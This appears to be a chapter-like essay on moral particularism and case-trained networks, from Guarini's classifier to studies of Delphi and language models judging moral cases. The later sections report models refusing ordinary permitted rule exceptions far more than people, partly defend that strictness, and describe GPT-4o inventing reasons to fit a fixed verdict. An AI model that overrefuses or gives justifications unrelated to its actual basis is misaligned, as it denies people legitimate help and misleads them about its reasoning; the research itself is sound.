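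Guarini compared two ways of training. In straight training, the target is 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also has to classify the shorter case it has received so far. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that straight training couldn't train. It also provides more information than full cases with one label each, because a target that changes when a phrase is added is direct evidence of the difference that phrase makes.

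The later simulations all used subcase training, with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Guarini reports results for two groups of test cases but no overall accuracy figure. In 33 test cases, someone kills and is thereby freed from an imposed burden, and the network classified all of these as impermissible. In another 33, someone allows a death and is freed from an imposed burden, and the network classified all of these as permissible. Both results matched the four training cases of each kind.

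These two groups come from a famous argument about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think they may disconnect themselves. Thomson argued that pregnancy resulting from rape is similar, so abortion is permissible in that case too. Guarini chose labels to match the views of someone who accepts the verdict about the violinist but thinks abortion is killing and is wrong. Guarini takes no side on abortion, but wanted to understand how such a person could come to see the two cases as similar.

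### Looking at the hidden units

Once the network has processed a case, its 24 hidden units have 24 values, so each case is a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which the points vary most. To show the first 14 of these directions in one picture, Guarini drew each case as a cone and used its position, size, tilt and colours to represent the case's values.

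The direction of greatest variation separated all 326 cases into permissible and impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. The network had received no information about which cases were similar, and this arrangement was a by-product of learning to classify them.

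Guarini also measured how close single cases were to each group, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. Suppose one group is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and another is centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A point at 6 is nearer to the centre of the second group, but it is 1.5 standard deviations from the first centre and 4 from the second, so by this measure it is closer to the first group.

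In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so she avoids being bedridden for nine months and is free from an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. But the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, as measured by Mahalanobis distance.

Guarini explains this with contributory standards, which are claims that a feature always counts in the same direction, though the amount may vary. In the hidden units, killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts for it, and the freedom outweighs the killing. The weights between the hidden units and the output keep these directions but change the amounts, so that the killing outweighs the freedom. Two further tests fit this explanation. For the case "Jill kills Jack" alone, the output was "impermissible". When Guarini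 replaced "kills" with a code the network had never received, and added only that freedom from an imposed burden results, the output was "permissible".

### Which holism does the network rule out?

On the view Guarini calls ultra holism, killing-to-escape-a-burden counts against an act as an indivisible whole, and its parts contribute nothing separately. This makes the arrangement of the cases hard to explain, because adding freedom from an imposed burden to a case generally moves it towards the permissible end. It also makes learning hard to explain. If cases have no parts that matter, a new case is no more like one earlier case than another, so a learner has no basis for judging it.

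Under extreme holism, the parts of a case can contribute separately, but they have no tendency to count one way or the other outside a particular case. Guarini argues that a learner would then have to store every case separately, as in a lookup table, and couldn't use what it had learned about killing in one case to judge a killing in another.

Particularists might reply with Dancy's point that past cases suggest what to look for without settling anything. Nate Jackson (2016) applies this point to imaginary cases in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. A network could learn from past cases used in this way, since it only needs features to matter in similar ways often enough for old cases to be useful. Guarini answers that anyone who says this has already accepted default tendencies, and so has given up extreme holism.

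Dancy accepts default tendencies too, since he believes in default reasons, so his own holism is only moderate. Guarini's objection to moderate holism has less to do with the network. Dancy says that a default reason needs explaining only when it doesn't count in its usual way. Guarini tests this with three cases about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit:

1. They can get out only by killing him.
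2. They can get out by wounding him badly.
3. They can get out by asking him to push a little harder.

In each case they do what is needed, and everyone else gets out. The killing seems morally more like the wounding than like the polite request. That makes sense if killing still counts against the act, even though saving everyone else outweighs it. But some of Guarini's colleagues thought the killing no longer counted, and asked for an explanation of why it would. So a reason that counts in its usual way can need explaining too, which shows that Dancy's test doesn't reliably pick out default reasons. Dancy could, however, give up the test and keep the idea of default reasons.

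In an earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini doubted that Dancy's particularism can explain why some cases seem more alike than others. The cave case is a good example, because the differences in similarity seem to depend on what each feature contributes.

### A particularist's answer

A particularist can accept most of what Guarini found. Dancy never said that cases are indivisible wholes, and moderate holism would lead us to expect a network in which killing usually counts against an act.

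Guarini's evidence for constant directions is mostly about general trends, and trends can hide exceptions. Suppose adding some feature moves 90 cases one unit towards "permissible" and 10 cases one unit the other way. The average move is 0.8 units towards "permissible", and a chart of all the cases would show a clear trend, even though the feature changed direction in a tenth of them. Guarini says the analysis hasn't gone far enough to show whether features in the network strengthen or weaken each other. It would take a similar analysis to show whether they ever reverse each other.

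The test with the unfamiliar code also looks like a way of asking what a feature would contribute on its own, which Dancy rejects. Guarini agrees that this question makes no sense if it means removing everything else relevant, including enablers. The revised test removes only the other contributing features and leaves the enablers and disablers in place. But Guarini admits that this works only if no contributing feature is also an enabler or a disabler. Clara's theft is both a contributing feature and a disabler, because it gives Ben a reason to take the book to the library and stops his borrowing from being a reason to return it to her. So the revised test fails for one of the most familiar examples in the debate.

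If the person who wrote the labels thought of killing as always bad and self-defence as always good, a network that learned the labels well would probably end up with these contributory standards. That would be evidence about the person's views, which a particularist would call oversimplified. Killing is also unlikely to show reversals, because Dancy allows a "privileged few" reasons that never vary, and killing may well be one of them. Cases about promises, jokes and borrowed books would be a better test.

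So the network is good evidence against ultra holism, which hardly anyone holds, and weak evidence against Dancy's view. Guarini also cautions that what is true of such a simple network may not be true of a more complex one.

### Four meanings of "particularist"

People who disagree about whether a network is a particularist may be using the word differently.

A particularist system might be one that uses no stated principle. The Moral Case Classifier qualifies, since nobody gave it any principles and it can't state any. But by that definition, people who order adjectives correctly without knowing a rule would also be particularists about grammar. Many generalists think that good judges follow principles they can't state, so a network like this doesn't refute their view.

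Calling a system particularist might mean that it computes no finite rule. No network with fixed weights qualifies if it starts each case in the same state. Suppose a case for Guarini's network can have any combination of the six motives and eight consequences. Since either person can be the one who acts and there are two possible actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸, or 65,536, possible cases. A list of the network's outputs for all of them would be a finite rule that matched the network exactly. This definition is too demanding to be useful, because Dancy's good judge would not qualify either.

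A third possibility is a system in which reasons change direction. The tiny pleasure network is one, and whether any larger network is too is an empirical question. In Guarini's network, each consequence gives 32,768 pairs of cases that differ only in whether it occurs. A computer could quickly check whether adding the consequence always moves the output the same way. If it did, the network would look generalist about that consequence. If it didn't, the consequence itself might have changed direction as a reason, or it might have changed the weight of another reason, as the folk music did in Lechler's bar.

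Finally, a particularist system might be one that infers no rule before judging. The Moral Case Classifier doesn't qualify, because its weights are already fixed when it gets the test cases. A program that stores labelled cases and looks for the closest one whenever it gets a new case would qualify, and one that uses transduction more or less would too. But this distinction is about when the computation happens, and the program that looks for the closest case might give exactly the same verdicts as a network that learned a rule in advance.

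None of these meanings quite matches Dancy's claim that sound judgment doesn't depend on principles. To apply that claim to a network, we have to know whether the finite rule in its weights is a principle, and being finite isn't enough to make a rule a principle.

A moral principle may need to be brief. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough to use as a premise when deciding what to do. "Killing counts against an act" is surveyable, but a printout of 65,536 verdicts or a long list of weights is not. If a few surveyable standards reproduced nearly all of a network's verdicts, it would be fair to call the network a generalist, even though it was trained only on cases.

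Guarini also describes a possibility between the two views. The features in some network might tend strongly to count in certain directions, and learning the cases might be impossible without such tendencies, yet the exceptions might be too numerous for anyone to list in a usable form. Learning would then require generality, as generalists hold, but nobody could put that generality into usable words, as particularists hold. Guarini doesn't claim that this is true of people or of the Moral Case Classifier, but it seems a plausible description of a much larger network.

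A principle also has to explain why acts are right or wrong. Suppose that Jack commits every wrong act in a set of training cases and Jill performs every right one. A network could then learn the rule "whatever Jack does is wrong", which is short and fits all the labels but doesn't explain why the acts are wrong. Even a sensible-looking standard in a network's weights explains, by itself, only why the network produces its outputs. It would take a moral argument to show that the same standard explains why acts are wrong.

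### Verdicts without reasons

It may be a mistake to call the network that learned to blame Jack either a particularist or a generalist. Particularists and generalists disagree about how people respond to moral reasons, and if a network only matches verdicts, it may not respond to reasons at all.

Graff argues for something close to this in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*. Drawing on McDowell and Wittgenstein, he says that people mostly extend a finite set of examples in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing. A network gets only a label such as "wrong", but a child who has done something wrong gets much more. A parent may mention a similar case, use a certain tone of voice, or ask how the child would feel if somebody did the same to them.

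Graff supports the worry with adversarial examples. A change to a picture too small for people to care about can make an accurate network classify a panda as a gibbon. A network that judges moral cases might make equally strange mistakes, and a larger training set might not prevent them. Giving a network everything relevant to a moral case is also harder than giving it everything in a picture. For example, what Ann owes her brother may depend on years of shared history that nobody has written down.

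Graff accepts that a network could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough. His main claim is that we couldn't tell that it had. When someone corrects Ben, he can say that he sees the point, and his tone and later behaviour help to show whether he does. When a network makes a mistake, its trainers can only add more cases and hope that it generalizes better. Guarini agrees that the Moral Case Classifier can't represent reasons or offer them to anyone, although a more complex system might use its hidden units to do so. (People can ask a chatbot for its reasons, but chatbots have learned from far more than labelled cases.)

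However, there are more ways to test a network than Graff suggests. To check whether a network has learned to blame Jack, we can swap the names and see whether the verdicts change. We can also remove the motive of revenge or add self-defence, and check that each change makes a sensible difference to the verdict. A network that passed thousands of such tests would be sensitive to the facts that are reasons, roughly as Ben's verdict is sensitive to Clara's theft. Critics could still say that the network doesn't treat these facts *as* reasons, just as a thermostat turns on the heating because a room is cold without treating the cold as a reason for anything.

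This is a fair point about networks, but it may not matter much to Dancy's original suggestion that someone could learn to classify acts without moral rules. A network could show this even if it understood nothing, just as a mechanical bird could show that a certain wing shape produces lift. Its success wouldn't support the shapelessness thesis, though. If a network got new cases right from their non-moral descriptions, and not by luck, the cases it had mastered would have to share a pattern that those descriptions capture. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is a pattern, though Dancy could still be right that nobody needs to state it.

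### Accurate about what?

So far, "getting cases right" has mostly meant agreeing with the labels. For the network that learned from 60 students, accuracy means agreement with the students. For the Moral Case Classifier, it means agreement with a set of views that Guarini chose for the purpose of study. On two groups of 33 test cases about imposed burdens, the classifier agreed with those views in all 66 cases. Someone who thinks that killing to escape such a burden is permissible would count only 33 of its answers as right.

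The gap between agreement and truth is easy to calculate if we suppose that every case has a correct verdict and that there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a system differs from its labels in 5% of cases, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, that makes 50 disagreements and 200 wrong labels. Let *k* be the number of disagreements that fall on wrong labels. In those *k* cases the system is right, because it has rejected a wrong verdict and there is only one other. It is wrong in the other 200 − *k* cases with wrong labels, where it copies the mistake. It is also wrong in the 50 − *k* cases where it rejects a correct label. Its total number of mistakes is therefore:

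(200 − *k*) + (50 − *k*) = 250 − 2*k*

Since *k* can be anything from 0 to 50, the system makes between 150 and 250 mistakes. Its true error rate is therefore between 15% and 25%, although its reported error rate would be 5%. If it disagreed with wrong and correct labels at the same rate, *k* would be 10 and the true error rate would be 23%. The rate would be 15% only if its teachers were wrong every time it disagreed with them.

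A system can be more reliable than its teachers if their mistakes are random slips. Suppose tired teachers press the wrong button in 20% of cases. A network with a suitable inductive bias might still learn the pattern behind the correct labels and get every case right. It would then disagree with 20% of its labels and look much worse than the system that disagreed with only 5%.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the network can learn them. Churchland warns that a narrow or skewed set of examples produces a skewed moral framework. Greene (2017) similarly argues that people need both representative data and good training to have good moral intuitions, and that when groups disagree about morality, training may simply reinforce their differences. If all of a network's teachers belong to one group, the network will probably learn that group's prejudices, and test cases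 labelled by the same teachers won't reveal them.

This brings back the reliability challenge. In the earlier notation, *f* gives the correct verdict on each situation and *g* gives the verdict a person would reach. Let *g* now stand for the teachers' verdicts and *h* for the network's. We can explain in detail why *h* resembles *g*, because the teachers' labels caused the changes in the network's weights. In that respect the network is less mysterious than the unconscious states that Werner thinks can ground moral knowledge. But realists would still have to explain why *g* resembles *f*, and the training process doesn't help them do so.

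Churchland might appeal to another kind of feedback. He thinks people learn from their failures in dealing with others as well as from their teachers. These failures have causes and effects, and they could correct a teacher's mistakes. But someone can get on well with other people and still judge wrongly. A slave owner in a slave-owning society might have had excellent manners, loyal friends and few conflicts with other people.

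## What experiments on models trained on human verdicts show

Guarini's network learned from 59 short cases. Other researchers have trained models on thousands or millions of human verdicts and then tested them on new cases. Their results help show whether a short list of principles could replace what a model has learned, whether a new detail changes its verdict when it should, and whether it responds to the right reasons. In most of these experiments, as with Guarini's network, a "correct" answer is only one that agrees with the labels.

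### Which systems are case-trained

Few of these models are case-trained systems, whose only moral training consists of cases labelled with verdicts. The clearest example is a neural network trained on data from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. For each dilemma, the training data contained 42 numbers describing the situation and a record of what a player chose. The data included no moral principles, and the network could not have taken one as input.

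Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, also learned from human judgments, but its training included general statements as well as cases. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) lists a collection of rules of thumb among the sources of Delphi's 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Another source, the dataset *Moral Stories* (2020), includes a rule of conduct in every story. Delphi's developers also started from a language model that had already learned from ordinary text.

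General-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Claude aren't trained only on cases either. The text they learn from is full of stated principles, and developers also train them on written guidance. If a model judges a new case well, a generalist can say that it learned the right principles from that text. If it judges badly, the reason may be that its developers trained it to follow instructions. Experiments on these models can show how they judge, but not what anyone could learn from cases alone.

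### Can a short list of principles match a network?

Players of the Moral Machine decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained several models on 80% of these decisions and tested them on the rest.

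The simpler models give each group a value and predict that players will usually save the group with the higher value. In the most accurate of these, the value of a group is:

*V* = *u*₁*a*₁ + … + *u*₂₀*a*₂₀ + *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂

There are 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. If the group includes the first kind, *a*₁ is 1, and *u*₁ is how much that kind counts. If the car would have to swerve to save the group, *b*₁ is 1, and if the group is crossing illegally, *b*₂ is 1. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are penalties. The chance that a player saves the group on the left is *e* to the power of that group's value, divided by the sum of *e* to the power of each group's value. So if the left group is worth one point more than the right, the model predicts that about 73% of players will save it.

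This is a list of contributory principles, each with a fixed weight. A girl always adds the same amount to the case for saving her group, whoever else is on the road. The reasons here are added together, whereas Ross thought they combined in more complex ways.

The list correctly predicted 76.3% of the test decisions. The neural network, which could combine its 42 numbers in far more complicated ways, predicted 77.4%. Neither could have come close to 100%, because players disagree. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. 77.9% of players saved the woman, so no prediction based only on the dilemma could be right more often than that.

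The network did much better than the list on this dilemma. It predicted that 79.7% of players would save the woman, while the list predicted only 41.1% because it penalized her for crossing illegally and for being in the car's path. Agrawal and colleagues looked at dilemmas like this and added six yes-or-no features to the list, each marking a type of comparison, such as humans against animals or old people against young ones. The list's accuracy rose to 77.1%, 0.3 percentage points below the network's. Adding the same features to the network improved it only when it had little data. With a lot of data, it had apparently learned these comparisons already.

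This result favors generalists. A list of 28 weights did almost as well as a network with more than 3,000 that had learned only from verdicts. Each addition to the list also helped less than the one before. Letting different characters count differently raised accuracy from 57.1% to 73.2%, the two penalties added 3.1 points, and the six comparisons added 0.8. If morality had endless exceptions, we might expect the list to keep falling well short of the network.

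Particularists can reply that the game leaves out most of what they think matters. A player can't learn that one pedestrian is running to help an injured driver or that another has promised to be somewhere. The six comparisons were also categories the game's designers had used to construct dilemmas, so it isn't surprising that they help predict the answers. Average accuracy is also a poor test for rare exceptions. If an exception comes up once in a thousand dilemmas, ignoring it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

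The improved list still left out some exceptions. Players generally saved humans over animals, but much less reliably when all the humans were criminals. Their reluctance to swerve also depended on who was on the road. A particularist might call these exceptions a disabler and an attenuator, but a generalist can cover them by adding two short clauses to the list.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used 15.2 million decisions to develop a more careful way to look for such clauses. Three features can interact in more than 11,000 ways, too many to test one by one. Looking for the list's worst predictions doesn't work well either, because many of those apparent errors come from flukes in the data. In one dilemma, 649 players apparently chose almost unanimously to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, while both the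 list and the network predicted the opposite. The researchers therefore compared the list with the network's predictions instead of the raw data, and added principles until the list was about as accurate as the network.

They also found three subtler patterns, which they called criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in new experiments. This supports generalism more strongly than a close fit to old data would, because it shows some of the exceptions were regular enough to be used to predict new participants' judgments.

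A rule can predict players' choices without being a moral principle. The six comparisons include fat against fit people and high against low social status. "Save the executive" may help to predict what players do, but few people would say that a pedestrian's high status makes it right to save them. A particularist could accept that the list describes the players very well but deny that it contains any moral principles.

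In the several years since these studies, researchers have given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models closely match people's average preferences but exaggerate them, so that they choose almost the same way every time. A model could be this consistent without following a rule. If 60% of people would save one group, a model that always saves that group might just be giving the most popular answer.

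### Does one added detail reverse the verdict?

Delphi takes a short description of an act and outputs a moral judgment. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. It also handled some small changes in the description well. Its verdict was "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. For throwing a ball it was "okay", for throwing a metal ball "dangerous", and for throwing a meatball "rude".

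Delphi also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, but killing a bear to save your child as acceptable. Ross could explain both verdicts without holism by saying that saving a child counts in favour of both acts but the explosion does far more harm. A verdict can change even though every reason keeps its direction. To find out whether a model treats reasons as holists say, we would need a detail that pushes its verdict one way in one case and the opposite way in another, and these examples don't include one.

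Talat and colleagues object to the whole project of predicting moral judgments from text. Some of Delphi's judgments aren't about morality. For example, its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", though doing so is hardly immoral, just unwise. Among the people who supplied the judgments and whose background is known, most were white Americans. Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging opinions can't replace ethics, because people work out ethical views partly by arguing with each other. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as only half of what is needed. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought we should revise our theories to fit our judgments about cases and also our judgments to fit our theories.

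The most important objection for particularists is that Delphi's descriptions give so little context. For example, "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't refer to an actual theft, and the only circumstance it mentions is the thief's boredom. Calling it wrong is more like accepting one of Thakral's generics, such as "stealing is wrong", than judging a case. Delphi may therefore have learned mostly from very specific generalizations, even where its sources don't call them rules.

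The *Moral Stories* dataset provides more context. Each story has a norm, a situation, a person with some aim, an action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and the consequences of each action. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a classifier trained on the dataset to tell moral actions from immoral ones. It classified 99.55% of 2,000 original test items correctly, close to the 99.8% reported for the dataset's original classifier. Fitzgerald then made small changes to 188 items, each meant to reverse the correct verdict, and accuracy fell to 51.58%.

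The classifier's score of 51.58% means that it correctly changed its verdict for about half of the changes that mattered. This doesn't suggest guessing, because a classifier that ignored the changes would have kept giving its old verdicts, which were no longer correct, and scored close to zero. It did best when Fitzgerald changed the setting (71% of 35 items) and worst when he changed an object (26% of 23 items). In one of the object changes, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The sentence is nearly the same, but the rule against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies.

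Fitzgerald also made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict:

| Change | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap genders or names | 324 | 100% |
| Replace the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one | 333 | 98.2% |
| Reword the action to suggest the wrong verdict | 328 | 71.65% |

Unlike the imaginary network in the previous section, which learned to blame Jack, the classifier hadn't learned to blame people with certain names. It also kept its verdict when the story stated a wrong norm, so it wasn't simply applying whatever rule appeared there. But wording influenced it a lot. Telling it that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space could change its verdict.

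A particularist could say that the classifier had learned what usually goes with wrongness, and so did badly when the usual connection failed. Dancy thinks people who rely on principles go wrong in the same way. However, the candy cigarettes example also fits Väyrynen's account of hedged principles, since someone who knows *why* it is bad to pressure children to smoke can see that sweets are different. The classifier seems not to have learned the point of a rule, a failure that generalists and particularists can both criticise.

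This was a small test, and Fitzgerald decided alone which changes reversed the verdict. He argues that rewording an action can suggest different facts. "Throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that donating them would have been easy. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes about wording may therefore have been reasonable.

### When to break a rule

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested exceptions more systematically. They collected 148 short cases and asked several hundred Americans whether it was okay to break the rule in each. The three rules prohibited jumping a queue, interfering with other people's property and "cannonballing" into the pool at an imaginary summer camp. The researchers invented the last rule for the study, so nobody could have learned its exceptions beforehand.

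People readily made exceptions for some reasons but not others. About 88% said that a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar could skip the queue, while fewer than 5% said the same about someone whose flight left in three hours. In one version of the pool case, the camp banned cannonballs because the noise distracted children in an art tent. When a bee was attacking a child and she needed to get into the water quickly, 70% of people thought she was allowed to jump in.

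Most people favoured keeping the rule in 60.8% of the cases, so a program that always said "no" would be right that often. Delphi was right 61.3% of the time, and nearly 98% of its mistakes came from forbidding something that most people would allow. Delphi could distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child, but it was barely better than that program at judging when someone could jump a queue.

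InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, gave better verdicts when Jin and colleagues first asked it a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Its F1, a score that penalizes a model for always giving the same answer, rose from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100, compared with 49.4 for random guessing. The model was especially bad at answering whether an act fitted the purpose of the rule, scoring slightly below random guessing. When it explained its verdicts, it usually just quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the case.

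A generalist would say the questions helped because exceptions to a rule have something in common, namely that they don't defeat its purpose or that something more important is at stake. Dancy could reply that the questions only gave the model a list of things to look out for, with no guidance on how much harm is too much or how to compare a customer's low blood sugar with everyone else's wait. Jin and colleagues also constructed their cases by varying purposes, benefits and harms, so the cases couldn't have revealed exceptions of an entirely different kind.

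Delphi and InstructGPT are now obsolete, but some much more capable models have also been too strict. For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral gave 303 people and 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta six situations in which someone might depart from a policy. Each situation had ten versions, which varied the size of the departure. In one situation, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people chose to buy it, but the models usually refused.

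People also paid attention to how large the exception was. Nearly 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only about 9% approved one 15 miles outside it. Many models refused both. OpenAI's models as a group refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions. Google's models were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people in 48.

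*Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families declined to help users get around unjust or absurd rules 75% of the time, even when the models discussed what was wrong with the rule in their answers. This resembles what Dancy calls "looking away" from the case. Most modern generalists would object to it too, since hedged principles are meant to stop applying when they no longer serve their purpose.

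But refusing to help isn't the same as judging that it would be wrong to break the rule. A model usually can't check a user's story, and anyone who wants to break a good rule can claim it is a bad one. This is the special pleading that worries Chappell. A model that refuses too often may therefore be following a sensible policy for a system that strangers try to manipulate, even if a person who knew the facts would help.

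Models can also change their verdicts too easily. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used one model to rewrite each conflict in several ways without changing what it was about, then asked four others, all from 2024 or early 2025, who was at fault.

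Trivial changes, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what we would expect by chance, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%. The form of the question mattered even more. Across three arrangements that varied where the instructions appeared or asked for free-form advice, a model gave the same verdict only 35.7% of the time.

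Neither side of the debate can easily defend these changes in verdict. If supervenience is true, the same act can't be right when Ben describes it and wrong when a friend does. A particularist might say that how people tell a story is evidence about them, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models use it as a clue to the social situation. That could justify some of the changes, but it can't explain why a verdict should depend on where the instructions appear.

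### Do the models respond to the right reasons?

A model could pass all of these tests and still get its verdicts right for the wrong reasons. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated how fine-tuned language models (existing models trained further on a smaller set of examples) extend what they have learned to new cases. For each new situation, they drew a sample of training examples and ranked them by how similar they were to it inside the model, giving more weight to examples the model had learned well. For between 97% and 99.8% of new situations, the model was more inclined to repeat the judgments from the top half of the ranking than those from the bottom half.

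This is roughly how a moderate particularist might expect Ben to judge. But Liu and colleagues doubt that the cases the models treat as similar are morally alike. Their examples are kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed. In the dataset, both involve the same basic moral concern, authority, but they have almost nothing else in common. A model that relies on similar topics and wording would have trouble connecting them.

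In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to identify the moral concern behind a situation. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 didn't help on one dataset and helped only slightly on another. The same model was almost perfectly accurate at telling positive from negative statements. This suggests that more cases don't always give a learner a better sense of moral similarity. But people may also disagree about which concern a case involves. The labels would then be partly arbitrary, and no amount of training would let a model predict them fully.

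Liu and colleagues also compared training on judgments alone with training that included some of the reasons behind them. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to give a judgment directly, or to name the moral concern first, or to state a rule of thumb first. They then measured how much the wording of its judgments overlapped with that of people's judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the model gives before its judgment | First dataset | Second dataset |
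|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| The moral concern | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| A rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |

Naming the concern improved results on both datasets, while stating a rule improved them on one and made them slightly worse on the other. A particularist could argue that "this is about fairness" directs attention to what matters without settling the verdict, and that this is all a learner needs. But the model had produced the rules itself, and a bad rule can lead to a bad judgment, so a generalist would want to know how well the model did with good rules.

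DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's answers about one policy, with or without explanations, and tested them on other policies. Yes-or-no answers alone sometimes helped, but explanations generally brought the models much closer to human judgment. After training on just 50 explained answers, OpenAI's models judged unrelated situations more as people do. The researchers conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide.

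This might suggest that cases aren't enough without principles. When people explained why they would let a customer return a shirt that had arrived torn, one wrote, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible." That general statement applies to many things besides shirts. Dancy would probably say that it only describes what mattered about this customer, as with Ben's remark about the stolen book. It is harder to explain on Dancy's view why the explanations helped with unrelated policies. The models may mainly have learned to be less strict, which would have brought them closer to people in most of these situations even without any understanding of the explanations.

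The explanations that models give may have little to do with their verdicts. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide about the $10.01 flour as a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. It refused to buy the flour and gave as its reason that the friend might be upset. As a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do, it also refused, this time saying that overspending by a cent could be "a minor breach of integrity". Different moral theories can agree on a verdict, but most people would expect a consequentialist to give more weight to the cake than to the extra cent. The model seems to have kept its verdict and found a reason to match each theory.

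In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications, but none checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis for its verdicts. One way to check would be to change the fact that a model cites and see whether its verdict changes.

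Snoswell and colleagues also complain that nearly all the tests give models a summary of the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work and testing the model on the last 1%. Their complaint is very important for particularism, because Dancy's good judge is above all someone who notices what matters. Anyone who mentions a library stamp when describing Ben's problem has already picked it out from everything else in the room. A model could do very well on such descriptions and still be unable to find the relevant facts for itself.

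Snoswell and colleagues want to test whether models are reasonable, rather than whether they agree with a supposedly correct answer. Among other things, a reasonable model would judge morally similar cases consistently and treat the considerations it cites as equally binding in other similar situations. Generalists should be able to accept this test, but holists will ask what counts as similar. Someone who returns an ordinary borrowed book because it was borrowed, but doesn't return the stolen book that Clara lent them, isn't treating borrowing as equally binding. If the test counted this as inconsistent, it would penalize the person for being right. To avoid that, its designers would have to specify in advance which differences matter.
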